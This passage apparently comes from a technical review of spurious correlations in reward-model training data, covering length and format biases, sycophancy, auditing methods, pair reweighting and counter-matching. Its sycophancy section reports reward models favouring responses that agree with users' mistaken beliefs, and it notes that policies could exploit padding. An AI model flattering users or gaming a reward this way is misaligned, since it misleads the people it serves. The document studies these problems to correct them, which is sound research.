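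By contrast, the models relied on length and compliance more heavily for unseen pairs than for pairs in their training data. Some of the pairs they memorized most in PRISM had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. The models had learned that longer is better and then memorized the exceptions, which does not help with new cases where a short answer is best.

The features explained only about a third of the variation in memorization, and five held-out models per pair give a noisy estimate. Verhoeven and colleagues also stress that these are associations, so they don't prove that changing the style of a response would change its score.

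### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what the user already believes, is the spurious feature with the clearest link from preference pairs to the trained policy. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, can create a gap between the rewards for agreeing and correcting. These are the discordant pairs of a matched case-control study. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits perfectly gives agreement the higher average reward exactly when the agreeing response's average log-odds of winning a mixed comparison are positive.

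Answers that agree with the user can win most of their comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose that 90 percent of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent are so bad that they win only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons with corrections, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so their average reward is lower. A reward model that could detect only agreement would learn to favour it. A model that could also recognise the bad answers would favour the other agreeing answers over corrections, but would still give agreeing answers a lower reward on average.

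The effect on a policy also depends on how often the policy already agrees. When optimization is light, the rise in agreement is proportional to the reward gap times p(1 − p), where p is the original share of agreeing responses. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.16 if the policy agrees 20 percent of the time and about 0.01 if it agrees 1 percent of the time. A spurious weight therefore has little effect at first if the policy almost never shows the feature.

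Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, either by suggesting a wrong answer or by challenging the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

The sign of this gap predicted whether best-of-N selection increased or reduced sycophancy. As N grew, selection chose agreeing responses more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the other prompts, which were the majority.

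Shapira and colleagues attribute the gap to people's preferences, and argue that a reward based directly on correctness should not favour agreement unless it is badly specified. Outcome-based pairs could still produce the same weight on agreement, even if every label is correct. When a question states the user's belief, a response that agrees with it is right whenever the user is. If users are right in 70 percent of the mixed pairs, agreement gains a weight of up to log(70/30), or 0.85, in a reward model that cannot check the answer. The model would then favour agreement with mistaken users too.

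### Tests on right and wrong answers

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a direct experiment on outcome-based pairs. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues planted cues unrelated to correctness, such as a date or a particular word, in correct answers. In other datasets they restricted the correct answers, for instance to numbers from 1 to 5. Either 10 or 90 percent of the training data followed the pattern. They trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on the chosen responses, then measured accuracy on ordinary questions.

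| Pattern in the correct answers | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% | Fine-tuning, 10% | Fine-tuning, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: contain "the", "number" or "in" | 77.5% | 78.1% | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| Mathematics: lie between 1 and 5 | 78.7% | 77.9% | 53.8% | 64.3% |
| Questions on a document: contain a date | 31.1% | 30.2% | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Questions on a document: found late in the text | 30.5% | 30.1% | 43.9% | 32.0% |
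| Questions on a document: always "no answer" | 30.9% | 28.4% | 46.5% | 10.8% |

Accuracy barely changed after DPO, which Shuieh and colleagues take as a sign that preference methods can be robust, especially in mathematics. But accuracy does not measure whether a policy learned the cue. A policy that put the word "number" into every solution could solve just as many problems, and they do not report how often the trained policies used the planted words or dates.

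The results on document questions also call for caution. DPO's accuracy there stayed between 28 and 31 percent whatever the cue, which suggests that training may not have changed the policies much. The choice of baseline is another problem. If the other pairs seldom differ on the cue, nearly all the pairs that do differ favour it in both the 10 percent and 90 percent settings, so by the counting rule the first is not a weak version of the second. A dataset without a planted cue would have been a better baseline.

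One published example also contains an unintended cue. The chosen solution divides 20 by 20 and states the answer, 1, while the rejected one mentions the division but stops before doing it. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour solutions that state a final answer, regardless of the cue under study. This preference would not be entirely spurious, because stating an answer is part of the task, but it would not help the model distinguish between two complete solutions.

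*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched for unplanned cues automatically in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A language model proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests kept those associated with the label. In the mathematics subset, an opening that offers to help solve the problem step by step had an odds ratio of 22.7 in favour of the chosen response. A reward model that only added 3.1 points for that opening would do well on pairs where just one response had it, without checking any mathematics. In the safety subset, the odds ratio for an apologetic refusal was 161. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

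Those odds ratios describe the benchmark, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses the patterns. Their experiments on text classifiers show that a pattern common in the training data may not affect a model's predictions. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10 in the training data, yet removing it from the text did not reliably change the predictions of either classifier they tested. Three others affected one classifier but not the other, although both had trained on the same data.

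Two further studies tested reward models trained on correctness labels for single steps or responses instead of pairs. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They lengthened steps without changing their meaning, either by repeating text or by having a language model restate them more wordily. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

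This is the opposite of what the earlier evidence on whole responses would suggest, but both findings can be true. Zheng and colleagues note that a very short step often fails to convey valid reasoning, so longer steps may be correct more often. Over a whole solution, extra length often comes from wrong turns or from reaching the token limit. The direction of a length bias therefore depends on whether the labels apply to steps or to whole solutions.

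The preference for long steps may also have reduced accuracy. When an uncorrected process reward model chose among 16 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the chosen solutions averaged 556 tokens and 44.8 percent were right. After Zheng and colleagues trained the model jointly with a second network that estimated the effect of length, the chosen solutions averaged 313 tokens and 49.2 percent were right. Subtracting a length penalty instead reduced the average to 495 tokens without changing accuracy, so length alone may not account for the improvement.

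Xu and colleagues removed parts of a solution before scoring it and recorded how much the score changed. Removing everything except the final answer generally changed scores most, and removing the second half often changed them more than removing the first. A reward model that recognised correct final answers and ignored the rest would not behave this way. In the test with 16 solutions, selection raised accuracy by 2.1 points with the full solutions and by 0.2 points with the second half hidden.

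Xu and colleagues also report results for an outcome reward model trained on labels for whole solutions. Using it to choose among eight solutions raised average accuracy from 24.8 to 35.2 percent. Accuracy was 32.2 percent with the first half of each solution hidden and 32.6 percent with the second half hidden, so the model evidently used information from the whole text. They report the size of the score changes but not their direction, so their figures don't establish that incomplete solutions receive lower scores.

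### What remains a prediction

The earlier analysis makes specific predictions about reward models trained on right-wrong pairs. The table sets them against the evidence.

| Feature | Predicted effect | Evidence | Status for right-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Lower scores for responses that stop early, because many exceeded the token limit | Xu and colleagues found that missing steps change scores, on models trained on single responses | Sensitivity measured for single responses; penalty only predicted |
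| Answer format | Higher scores for whichever format the checker accepts | Studies have measured checkers' errors but not the resulting reward models | Only predicted |
| Length | Lower scores for long responses where these are more often wrong | Zheng and colleagues found higher scores for longer steps | Measured for steps, with the opposite sign; only predicted for whole responses |
| Signs of the generator | Higher scores for the style of the model that supplies more right answers | Verhoeven and colleagues found an association in human preferences | Only predicted |
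| Planted words or dates | Higher scores for responses with the cue | Shuieh and colleagues found little change in accuracy after DPO | Effect on accuracy measured; weight only predicted |
| Agreement with the user | Higher scores for agreeing if users are usually right | Shapira and colleagues found higher scores for agreement on 30 to 40 percent of prompts, with public reward models | Only predicted |

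Answer format is probably the easiest of these to test. A developer could write the same correct answers as fractions and as decimals, then label them with a checker that accepts only one form. They could then train a reward model on the resulting pairs and compare its scores for the two forms. Testing truncation would require two pools of responses from the same policy, one with a tight token limit and one with a generous limit.

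### Auditing a dataset and its reward model

A developer with a preference dataset and a trained reward model can check for such weights without waiting for these experiments. The developer can first list features that a short program can detect, such as a final answer in a box, a numbered list, a stock opening, an unfinished last sentence or a length above some threshold. The model that wrote each response and its stage of training at the time also belong on the list. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose patterns, which can add features nobody thought of. They withhold the labels from that model and test each pattern on a second part of the data to guard against coincidences.

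For each feature, let b be the number of pairs in which only the chosen response has it and c the number in which only the rejected response does. The estimated weight is log(b/c), with a standard error of √(1/b + 1/c). With counts of 60 and 40, the ratio is 1.5 and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 2.2, so the imbalance could be chance. With counts of 600 and 400, the interval runs from 1.3 to 1.7. These intervals assume independent pairs, so if the pipeline reuses responses, the developer should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

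If the response pool still exists, the developer can repeat the count on right-wrong pairs drawn from it at random. The difference between the two log ratios estimates what the selection rule added. A ratio that is already far from 1 in the random pairs points to confounding, an error in the labels or a feature that really helps. Counting easy and hard prompts separately is also useful, because an overall split of 60 to 40 could combine 45 to 5 on one group with 15 to 35 on the other.

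The second step is to test the reward model on rewritten responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. One or two hundred responses per feature are enough to detect a large effect. A language model rewrites each response to add the feature, then rewrites that version to remove it, and the reward model scores both rewrites. The checker should also label both. If the labels differ when only the answer's format has changed, the labeling is at fault. If the labels match, someone still needs to check a sample for altered reasoning.

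The average score gap is the right quantity to compare with log(b/c). The share of pairs in which the version with the feature wins can mislead, because a model with a weight of 0.41 on the feature scores that version higher every time if nothing else differs. The following invented results from 10,000 pairs show how the two measurements combine.

| Feature | Only chosen has it | Only rejected has it | log(b/c) | Average score gap on rewrites |
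|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer in a box | 1,200 | 300 | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| Restates the question first | 900 | 600 | 0.41 | 0.0 |
| Numbered steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.8 |

The reward model probably learned to favour boxed answers from the pairs, since the score gap is close to what the imbalance predicts. Its scores don't depend on whether a response restates the question, so the imbalance in that feature needs no correction for this model, though a different network trained on the same pairs might learn to use it. The preference for numbered steps must come from something else, possibly the model's earlier training, a correlated feature or an interaction that the overall count conceals.

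The comparison is approximate because a large network's score has no fixed scale. With labels from an answer checker, longer training can widen every gap. Dividing each gap by the average gap between chosen and rejected responses makes models easier to compare. Rewriting is also imperfect. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 rewritten texts by hand and found that 94 still had the original label. They also point out that no edit can hold every other property of a text fixed.

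The audit also does not determine whether a feature is spurious. A preference for boxed answers is harmless if the instructions ask for a box, and a preference for complete solutions is desirable. The developer has to decide which features should affect the score before choosing whether to reweight the pairs or collect different ones.

After any such correction, the reward model needs to be tested again for every spurious feature. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of FsfairX that other researchers had trained further to remove several known biases, but not formatting biases. This version favoured bold text in 77.5 percent of pairs, down from 95.5 percent, but favoured lists in 84 percent, up from 68.5 percent.

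## Reweighting the pairs

An audit may show that a pairing rule has distorted the scores, or that a reward model has learned a feature it should ignore. The developer can then change how much each existing pair counts in training. Reweighting replaces the average Bradley-Terry loss with

(w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i and wᵢ is its weight. Epidemiologists weight subjects in the same way. If a study includes members of some group at half the proper rate, each of them counts twice. To find the right weights, a developer has to know what the pairs should represent and how the actual pairs differ from it.

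### Choosing a target

The simplest target for reweighting is the response pool. Weights can correct for the selection rule, so that the reward model learns what it would have learned from random right-wrong pairs. They don't correct the pool's own confounding or label errors. A developer who still has the whole pool can draw new random pairs instead. Weights help when the unselected responses are gone but the selection rule was recorded.

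The pairs could instead be weighted to represent the prompts that users will send. If algebra makes up 80 percent of the pairs but only 20 percent of users' questions, algebra pairs get a weight of 20/80, or 0.25, and the others get 80/20, or 4. Unequal weights make the data less informative. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, estimates how many equally weighted pairs would be as informative. For 100 pairs weighted this way, it is about 31.

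A more ambitious target is the set of responses that a policy will write after further training. Each response's weight is then its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. In the earlier example of two policies, a reward model trained on pairs from policy A added 1.4 points for length. Reweighting A's responses to represent those of policy B gives the long right answers an average weight of 10/32 and the long wrong ones an average weight of 30/8. With these weights, the reward model subtracts 1.1 points for length, which is correct for policy B.

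With real text, these ratios vary widely because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 500 tokens is 1 percent more likely under the new policy, the ratio for the response is about 145, and a few pairs with such ratios can dominate training. *WPO* (2024), an early method for weighting DPO data by policy, uses a milder rule that gives a pair more weight when the policy being trained is likely to generate both responses. This brings the weighted data closer to what the policy would generate, but doesn't reproduce its distribution exactly.

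### Undoing a known selection rule

The selection probabilities s(1, x, y) and s(0, x, y), for responses labelled right and wrong, give each pair the inverse probability weight

w = 1 / [ s(1, x, y⁺) × s(0, x, y⁻) ].

A pair that the pipeline had a one-in-four chance of keeping counts four times, so on average it stands for itself and the three similar pairs that the pipeline dropped.

Suppose that half of all responses were long, and that length was unrelated to correctness, before the developer dropped half of the long correct responses. In random pairs formed after the drop, the chosen response is the only long one a sixth of the time, and the rejected response is the only long one a third of the time. Giving pairs with a long chosen response a weight of 2 makes the two groups equal again, so the reward model learns no preference for length.

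The developer can also leave the weights alone and put the correction inside the loss as an offset. Let b(x, y) = log s(1, x, y) − log s(0, x, y), which is the amount that selection adds to the learned score. The loss becomes

−log σ( [r(x, y⁺) + b(x, y⁺)] − [r(x, y⁻) + b(x, y⁻)] ).

The known term b now accounts for the effect of selection, so r only has to fit the rest. After training, the developer uses r alone. In the example, b is −0.69 for long responses and 0 for short ones. When r gives a long and a short response the same score, this loss already predicts that the short one is chosen two-thirds of the time, which matches the data.

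The weight requires only the probabilities that the pipeline kept the chosen response as a right answer and the rejected one as a wrong answer. The offset also requires knowing how the rule would have treated each response with the opposite label, but it keeps every pair at full weight. Weights are safer if the scoring function is too simple to represent the log-odds, because the weighted loss has the same average as the loss on random pairs from the pool. The offset has no such guarantee when the model is misspecified.

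Strong selection rules make weighting impractical. If the pipeline pairs the shortest of four right answers with a random wrong one, the selection probability of a right answer is (1 − F)³, where F is the share of right answers that are shorter. The weight is 8 for a chosen response of median length and 1,000 for one at the 90th percentile. The average squared weight is infinite, so the ratio of effective sample size to dataset size falls towards zero as the dataset grows. An offset of 3 log(1 − F) avoids this, but the developer has to estimate F for both responses from the lengths of other right answers to the same prompt, and has to sample new answers if the pipeline has discarded those.

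### Making prompts count equally

To offset the surplus of pairs from prompts with middling pass rates, a developer can divide each pair's weight by the number of pairs from its prompt. This removes most but not all of the imbalance, because some prompts supply no pairs. With eight responses per prompt, 99 percent of prompts with a 50 percent pass rate yield at least one right and one wrong response, compared with 34 percent of prompts with a pass rate of 5 or 95 percent.

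The table returns to the invented dataset with equal numbers of prompts at three pass rates.

| Pass rate | Share of training, unweighted | Divided by pairs per prompt | Also corrected for prompts without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 72% | 60% | 33% |
| 95% | 14% | 20% | 33% |

For the last column, the developer also divides the weight by the chance that a prompt yields any pair, which raises it by a factor of about 3 at pass rates of 5 and 95 percent. The choice of weights can change what a simple reward model learns. In the earlier example, length helped on prompts with a 50 percent pass rate and hurt on those with a 5 percent pass rate, and a model with one coefficient for length learned an odds ratio of 2.1 from the unweighted pairs. Dividing by pairs per prompt lowers this to 1.7, and adding the last column's correction lowers it to 1.03, but none of these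 values is right for either kind of prompt.

The extra correction also depends on the true pass rate, which the developer has to estimate. If a prompt with a true rate of 5 percent yields any pairs, it usually has one right response out of eight, so its observed rate is 12.5 percent. A developer who used that figure would calculate a correction of 1.5 instead of 3.

Giving hard prompts more weight also increases the effect of label errors. In the earlier pool of prompts with true rates of 50 and 5 percent, dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs from its prompt has the same effect as taking one pair from each usable prompt, which left 21 percent of the chosen responses wrong. Giving the two kinds of prompt equal total weight raises the weighted share of wrong chosen responses to 27 percent.

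### Restoring the pass rate

A pointwise model, which predicts the label of one response at a time, can use the standard weights for case-control data. Each case gets the share of cases in the population divided by their share in the sample, and each control gets the corresponding ratio for controls. Half of the responses in the pairs are right, so for a prompt with pass rate p the weights are

2p for right responses and 2(1 − p) for wrong ones.

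At a pass rate of 10 percent, the weights are 0.2 for right responses and 1.8 for wrong ones, which divides the odds of being right by 9. The earlier model, trained on balanced pairs, predicted a 79 percent chance of being right for a response that was right 30 percent of the time. The weights bring that prediction back to 30 percent, but they reduce the effective sample size from 100 responses to 61. Subtracting log 9 from the model's log-odds after training makes the same correction without reducing the effective sample size, provided the model can represent the log-odds.

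Sometimes only the overall pass rate is available, like the share P that Cornfield needed from outside his tables. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 50 percent and half have one of 5 percent, with equal numbers of pairs from each. The overall rate is 27.5 percent, so every right response gets a weight of 0.55 and every wrong one 1.45. The model's average prediction is then correct overall, but it averages 27.5 percent on both kinds of prompt, because pairing removed the differences in pass rate between prompts and the overall rate can't restore them.

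These weights have no effect in the Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair contains one right and one wrong response, so every pair from a prompt would get the same factor, and the prompt term cancels that factor, whatever its value.

### What a dataset builder should keep

Each of these corrections depends on facts that the finished pairs don't contain.

| Purpose | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| Undo the pairing rule | The rule, the number of right and wrong responses it chose from, and any lengths or scores it used |
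| Weight prompts equally | The number of pairs from each prompt, and the prompts that yielded none |
| Restore pass rates | The number of responses sampled and the number labelled right, for every prompt |
| Represent a later policy | The model, sampling settings and log-probability behind each response |

Keeping every response with its label is better still. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, does this for its correctness tests, keeping 32 responses per prompt. Anyone with such a pool can calculate pass rates, draw random pairs or try another pairing rule. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since at two kilobytes per response, 32 responses to each of 10,000 prompts need about 640 megabytes. For training data, keeping the log-probabilities is especially important, because nobody can recalculate them once the model that wrote the responses is gone.

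### Balancing a feature

When the selection probabilities are unknown, a developer may choose weights that remove an observed imbalance. If the chosen response is longer in 60 of 100 pairs and shorter in 40, weighting the first group by 1 and the second by 1.5 gives each a total weight of 60. By the counting rule, a reward model whose only feature is length then has a coefficient of zero. The effective sample size is 96, so the correction loses very little precision.

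A larger imbalance reduces the effective sample size more. If the chosen response is longer in 90 pairs and shorter in 10, the weights are 1 and 9, and the effective sample size falls to 36. In general, if the chosen response is longer in a share h of the pairs, balancing multiplies the effective sample size by 4h(1 − h). Balancing three unrelated features, each split 90 to 10, would reduce the effective sample size from 100 to about 5. Capping the weights preserves more of the sample size but removes only part of the imbalance. With a maximum weight of 3 in the single-feature case, the effective sample size is 80, and the learned weight for the feature falls from 2.2 to 1.1 instead of to zero.

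A more serious problem is that better answers sometimes have to be longer. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 pairs, one response gives a complete derivation and the other skips steps. The complete response is always longer, and it is chosen in 30 of these pairs. In the other 60 pairs, the two responses are equally complete, and the chosen one is longer in exactly half. The chosen response is then longer in 60 of the 100 pairs. A reward model that can detect both features learns to add log(30/10), or 1.1 points, for completeness and nothing for length, so it has no length bias to correct.

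Balancing the pairs by length makes those in which the rejected response is longer count 1.5 times, including those in which the two responses are equally complete. The reward model therefore learns to subtract log 1.5, or 0.41 points, from the longer response. It still adds 1.1 points for completeness, but a complete answer is always longer than an incomplete one, so its net advantage is 0.69 points. The weights act as a new selection rule that favours pairs in which the right answer is shorter, and they shift the score for length by the same amount whatever caused the original imbalance.

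The developer could avoid this by balancing length only among pairs that are equally complete, which need no balancing in this example, but that requires a measure of completeness. If the reward model can't detect completeness, the decision is harder because length is its only evidence of a complete derivation. Balancing length then makes the model less accurate on similar pairs but also harder for a policy to exploit with padding.

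### Learning weights from a benchmark

A developer can specify how the trained model should behave, rather than name a feature, and search for weights for the pairs that produce this behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this for a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 74,508 pairs from version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. They first removed 2,504 pairs in which truncation had cut off both responses, leaving the two members identical.

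The target came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each right and wrong response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal comparisons, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in Hard comparisons. A model that relies on length or formatting does well on Easy comparisons and badly on Hard ones.

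To calculate the weights, Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the training data well. Across these versions, they measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on each part of the benchmark. If the two rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. They call this response the pair's susceptibility. They then solved for the smallest set of weight changes that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and trained a new model on the reweighted pairs. One target used only the difficulty levels, while another set separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question.

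| Accuracy | Unweighted | Target by difficulty | Target by difficulty and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The weights clearly reduced the model's preference for elaborate responses but did little to improve its judgement of content, which the Normal comparisons measure most directly. With the target by difficulty, Hard accuracy rose unevenly, from 29.9 to 65.9 percent on chat and from 21.4 to 35.2 percent on mathematics, but only from 29.1 to 29.4 percent on code. The mathematics and code labels come from reference answers and unit tests, so those pairs are the closest to outcome-based pairs.

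The same weights cut Easy accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 percent on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response to these questions is a full answer, and the wrong one is a short refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beat a refusal less than half its length. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and kept the overall gain on Hard comparisons. This is a practical example of the problem with balancing length, since a full answer to a harmless question has to be longer than a refusal.

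Length alone doesn't account for the weights. In a single run, Wang and colleagues used weights of a similar scale that depended only on the difference in length. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0 percent, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3 percent and RewardBench 2 accuracy dropped by 9.4 points. They did not tune this version, so a weaker length correction might do better.

Of the calculated weights, 5.3 percent were negative with the target by difficulty and 18.1 percent with the more detailed target. Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs. A swap overrules somebody's opinion when the data are human preferences, but in an outcome-based dataset it would train the reward model to prefer an answer that the checker marked wrong, so setting negative weights to zero seems safer there.

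Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The resulting weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points on smaller and larger models from the same family, but by only 2.8 points on a model from another family. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent test, although they also consulted it when choosing their settings.

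### Learning weights from a small trusted dataset

A small set of reliable pairs can replace the benchmark. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, begin with equal weights and train a reward model for part of a run. They then measure its loss on the reliable pairs and differentiate through the training steps to calculate how a small change in each training weight would have changed that loss. They adjust the weights accordingly, continue training and repeat the procedure over several runs.

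The main training set contained 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. One trusted set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and code, labeled by qualified annotators or by mathematical correctness. On an equally large test set of the same kind, a half-billion-parameter model trained without weighting the pairs had a loss of 0.663. Giving both responses the same score would produce a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about this kind of pair. Training with learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

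In a separate comparison, continuous weighting also did better than keeping only the most useful pairs, with a loss of 0.578 against 0.619 for the best of three selection methods. When one method kept only the top 10 percent of pairs, the test loss rose to 1.739, and the chosen response was the shorter one in 81 percent of the pairs, compared with 40 percent in the full data. Driss and colleagues suggest that such a skew could teach the reward model to use length as a shortcut, but they did not test whether it caused the higher loss.

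Two of their experiments resemble problems with outcome labels. In one, they mixed 45,000 human-labelled pairs with 110,000 pairs labelled by a language model, whose labels matched people's 68 percent of the time. The unweighted mixture did no better than the human labels alone, but the weighted mixture did better than either source. A developer with a small, strictly checked dataset and a large, leniently judged one could try the same approach.

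In the other experiment, Driss and colleagues compared three ways to use scarce trusted pairs: adding all of them to the training data, using all of them to learn weights, and using 250 to learn weights while training on the rest. The third option gave the lowest test loss at every budget they tried. This suggests that a few hundred carefully audited pairs could be more useful for setting weights than as additional training data.

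Weights for individual pairs can't be applied to new data, so Driss and colleagues also trained a small formula that calculates a pair's weight from numerical representations of the prompt and both responses. They trained it on 45,000 human-labelled pairs with a small model, then applied it to the full set of votes and to models with up to 7 billion parameters, where it still improved on equal weights.

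The method can overfit the trusted set. With 3,000 trusted pairs on specialised questions, the first few updates lowered the test loss in some runs, but later updates raised it while still lowering the loss on the trusted pairs. Using a separate set to decide when to stop can catch this, but not a bias that the trusted pairs share with the test pairs. If somebody built both sets by choosing the shortest right answer, the weights would favour training pairs that reward short answers, which would lower the test loss and hide the bias.

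### Weights from a judge of bias

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, calculate a factor for each pair from a language model's opinion of it. The judge estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. The factor is

β = σ( k(θ − D) ),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With their main settings, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a pair with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95 and a pair with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05.

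They describe this as downweighting suspect pairs, but β does not multiply the loss. It multiplies the score difference inside it:

−log σ( β[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] ).

Suppose a question appears four times in the data. Three labels favour the biased answer, with a β of 0.05, and one favours the correct answer, with a β of 0.95. Without any correction, the best-fitting reward model scores the biased answer log 3, or 1.1 points, higher. Using β as an ordinary weight that multiplies the loss puts the correct answer 1.9 points ahead. Putting β inside the loss increases that lead to 2.6 points, because a low β also raises the probability the model assigns to labels that contradict its scores.

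Most of this result comes from the judge. In the version where β multiplies the loss, the labels contribute −1.1 points and the judge +3.0. The method therefore replaces the labeled preference with the judge's wherever the judge is confident.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke 29 biases. They made the biased answer the chosen one in three of every four training pairs, trained a reward model, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy chose the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training and 1.8 percent after training with β fixed at 1. Other fixed values did no better, as expected, since a constant β only changes the scale of the scores.

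The gains depended heavily on how often the judge correctly identified the more biased answer. Compared with training with a fixed β, accuracy rose by more than 80 points on all 21 biases where the judge was right over 85 percent of the time. On the four where the judge was right less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most one point. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues used the judge's estimate for the question as a whole instead of for the chosen answer, and the benefit disappeared. This fits the selection formula, because a factor that is the same whichever response is chosen cannot change which response the labels favour.

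A similar factor could reduce the weight of correct answers that a judge flags as possibly reached by a shortcut. This experiment is only indirect evidence for that use, because its biased labels were artificial and its judge only compared two short answers. The expert checks of mathematical reasoning showed that judging whether a long solution is sound is harder.

### When weights have little effect

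Reweighting can't recover cases that are missing from the pairs, so filling those gaps requires new pairs. If the pipeline dropped every long right answer, the weighted data still describe only the short ones. Prompts that the policy never solves are missing too. Prompts that it rarely solves pose nearly the same problem in practice. At a pass rate of 0.1 percent, eight responses include a right one less than 1 percent of the time, so each such prompt that does supply pairs would have to represent about 125 prompts.

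Estimated weights can also look reasonable but correct very little. Pan and Pan could check this directly because their experiment with edited arithmetic problems also measured the rate over all problems. They tried to remove GLM-5.3's 7.4-point gap by weighting each correctly answered problem by the inverse of its estimated probability of being answered correctly, given its number of editable operations.

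| Method | Estimated share of answers that changed correctly |
|---|---|
| Right answers only, unweighted | 58.1% |
| Weighted, with a smooth curve for the probability of a right answer | 56.4% |
| Weighted, with a separate probability for each number of operations | 55.5% |
| All problems, measured directly | 50.7% |

The weights removed 23 percent of the gap with the smooth curve and 34 percent with separate probabilities. The weights themselves showed no sign of a problem. With the smooth curve, they ranged only from about 1.5 to 3.8, and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. They left most of the gap because right answers differed from wrong ones even among problems with the same number of operations. Among problems with eight operations, for instance, the answer changed correctly on 50 percent of those originally answered correctly, compared with 41 percent overall. A developer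 who estimates selection probabilities from prompt difficulty alone faces the same risk.

A large network that fits every pair can reduce the weighted loss towards zero whatever the weights are, a difficulty that epidemiologists seldom face. When the score gap m is large, the loss on a pair is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by w gives e^(−(m − log w)). A pair with a weight of 9 therefore needs a gap about 2.2 points wider to reach the same loss as a pair with a weight of 1. This difference matters a great deal when gaps are around one point but hardly at all when they are around 20.

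In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that weights changed what their networks learned early in training, but the effect faded as training continued, although some forms of regularisation preserved part of it. A reply, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), attributed the problem to the usual loss, which falls exponentially as the gap grows. Weights kept their influence with a loss that falls more slowly. Driss and colleagues describe the evidence on reweighting as mixed, but found it effective in their own experiments.

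The weights in the recent experiments may have worked for two reasons. Wang and colleagues and Driss and colleagues trained each final model for one pass over the data, which leaves less opportunity to memorise individual pairs. Horter and colleagues trained for three passes, but their data contained the same question with opposite labels. No reward model can fit both labels, so the weights always affect the compromise between them. An answer checker always gives the same text the same label, so a model can more easily fit outcome-based pairs completely, and a long training run can more easily cancel the effect of the weights.

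A developer can test for this by repeating the audit on rewritten responses after training with the new weights. If the score gap for the feature has barely changed, a shorter run or stronger regularisation may restore the weights' effect. Discarding pairs is a cruder alternative. When the chosen response is longer in 90 of 100 pairs, the developer could keep ten of those 90 at random, along with the ten in which it is shorter. This leaves 20 pairs, fewer than the effective sample size of 36 from reweighting, but the network cannot fit the 80 discarded pairs.

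## Collecting different pairs

If the response with headings is chosen in every pair where only one response has them, no set of positive weights on the pairs can remove the preference for headings. The developer then needs to collect different pairs.

### Choosing wrong responses that have the feature

In counter-matching, epidemiologists choose controls that differ from the case on a known exposure. Cologne and Langholz (2007) explain the design in *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies*, using the long-term study of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors. Investigators can look up a radiation dose for each of the 120,000 members, but they need interviews to learn about other risk factors for breast cancer. High doses are rare, so most cases and most randomly chosen controls have low doses. Matching on dose would make it impossible to estimate the effect of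 dose. With counter-matching and one control per case, a case with a high dose gets a control with a low dose, and vice versa.

Cologne and Langholz simulated a study of the combined effect of radiation and never having given birth. With three controls per case, counter-matching detected a joint risk greater than the sum of the separate risks in 94 percent of runs, compared with 62 percent for matching on dose and 38 percent for random controls.

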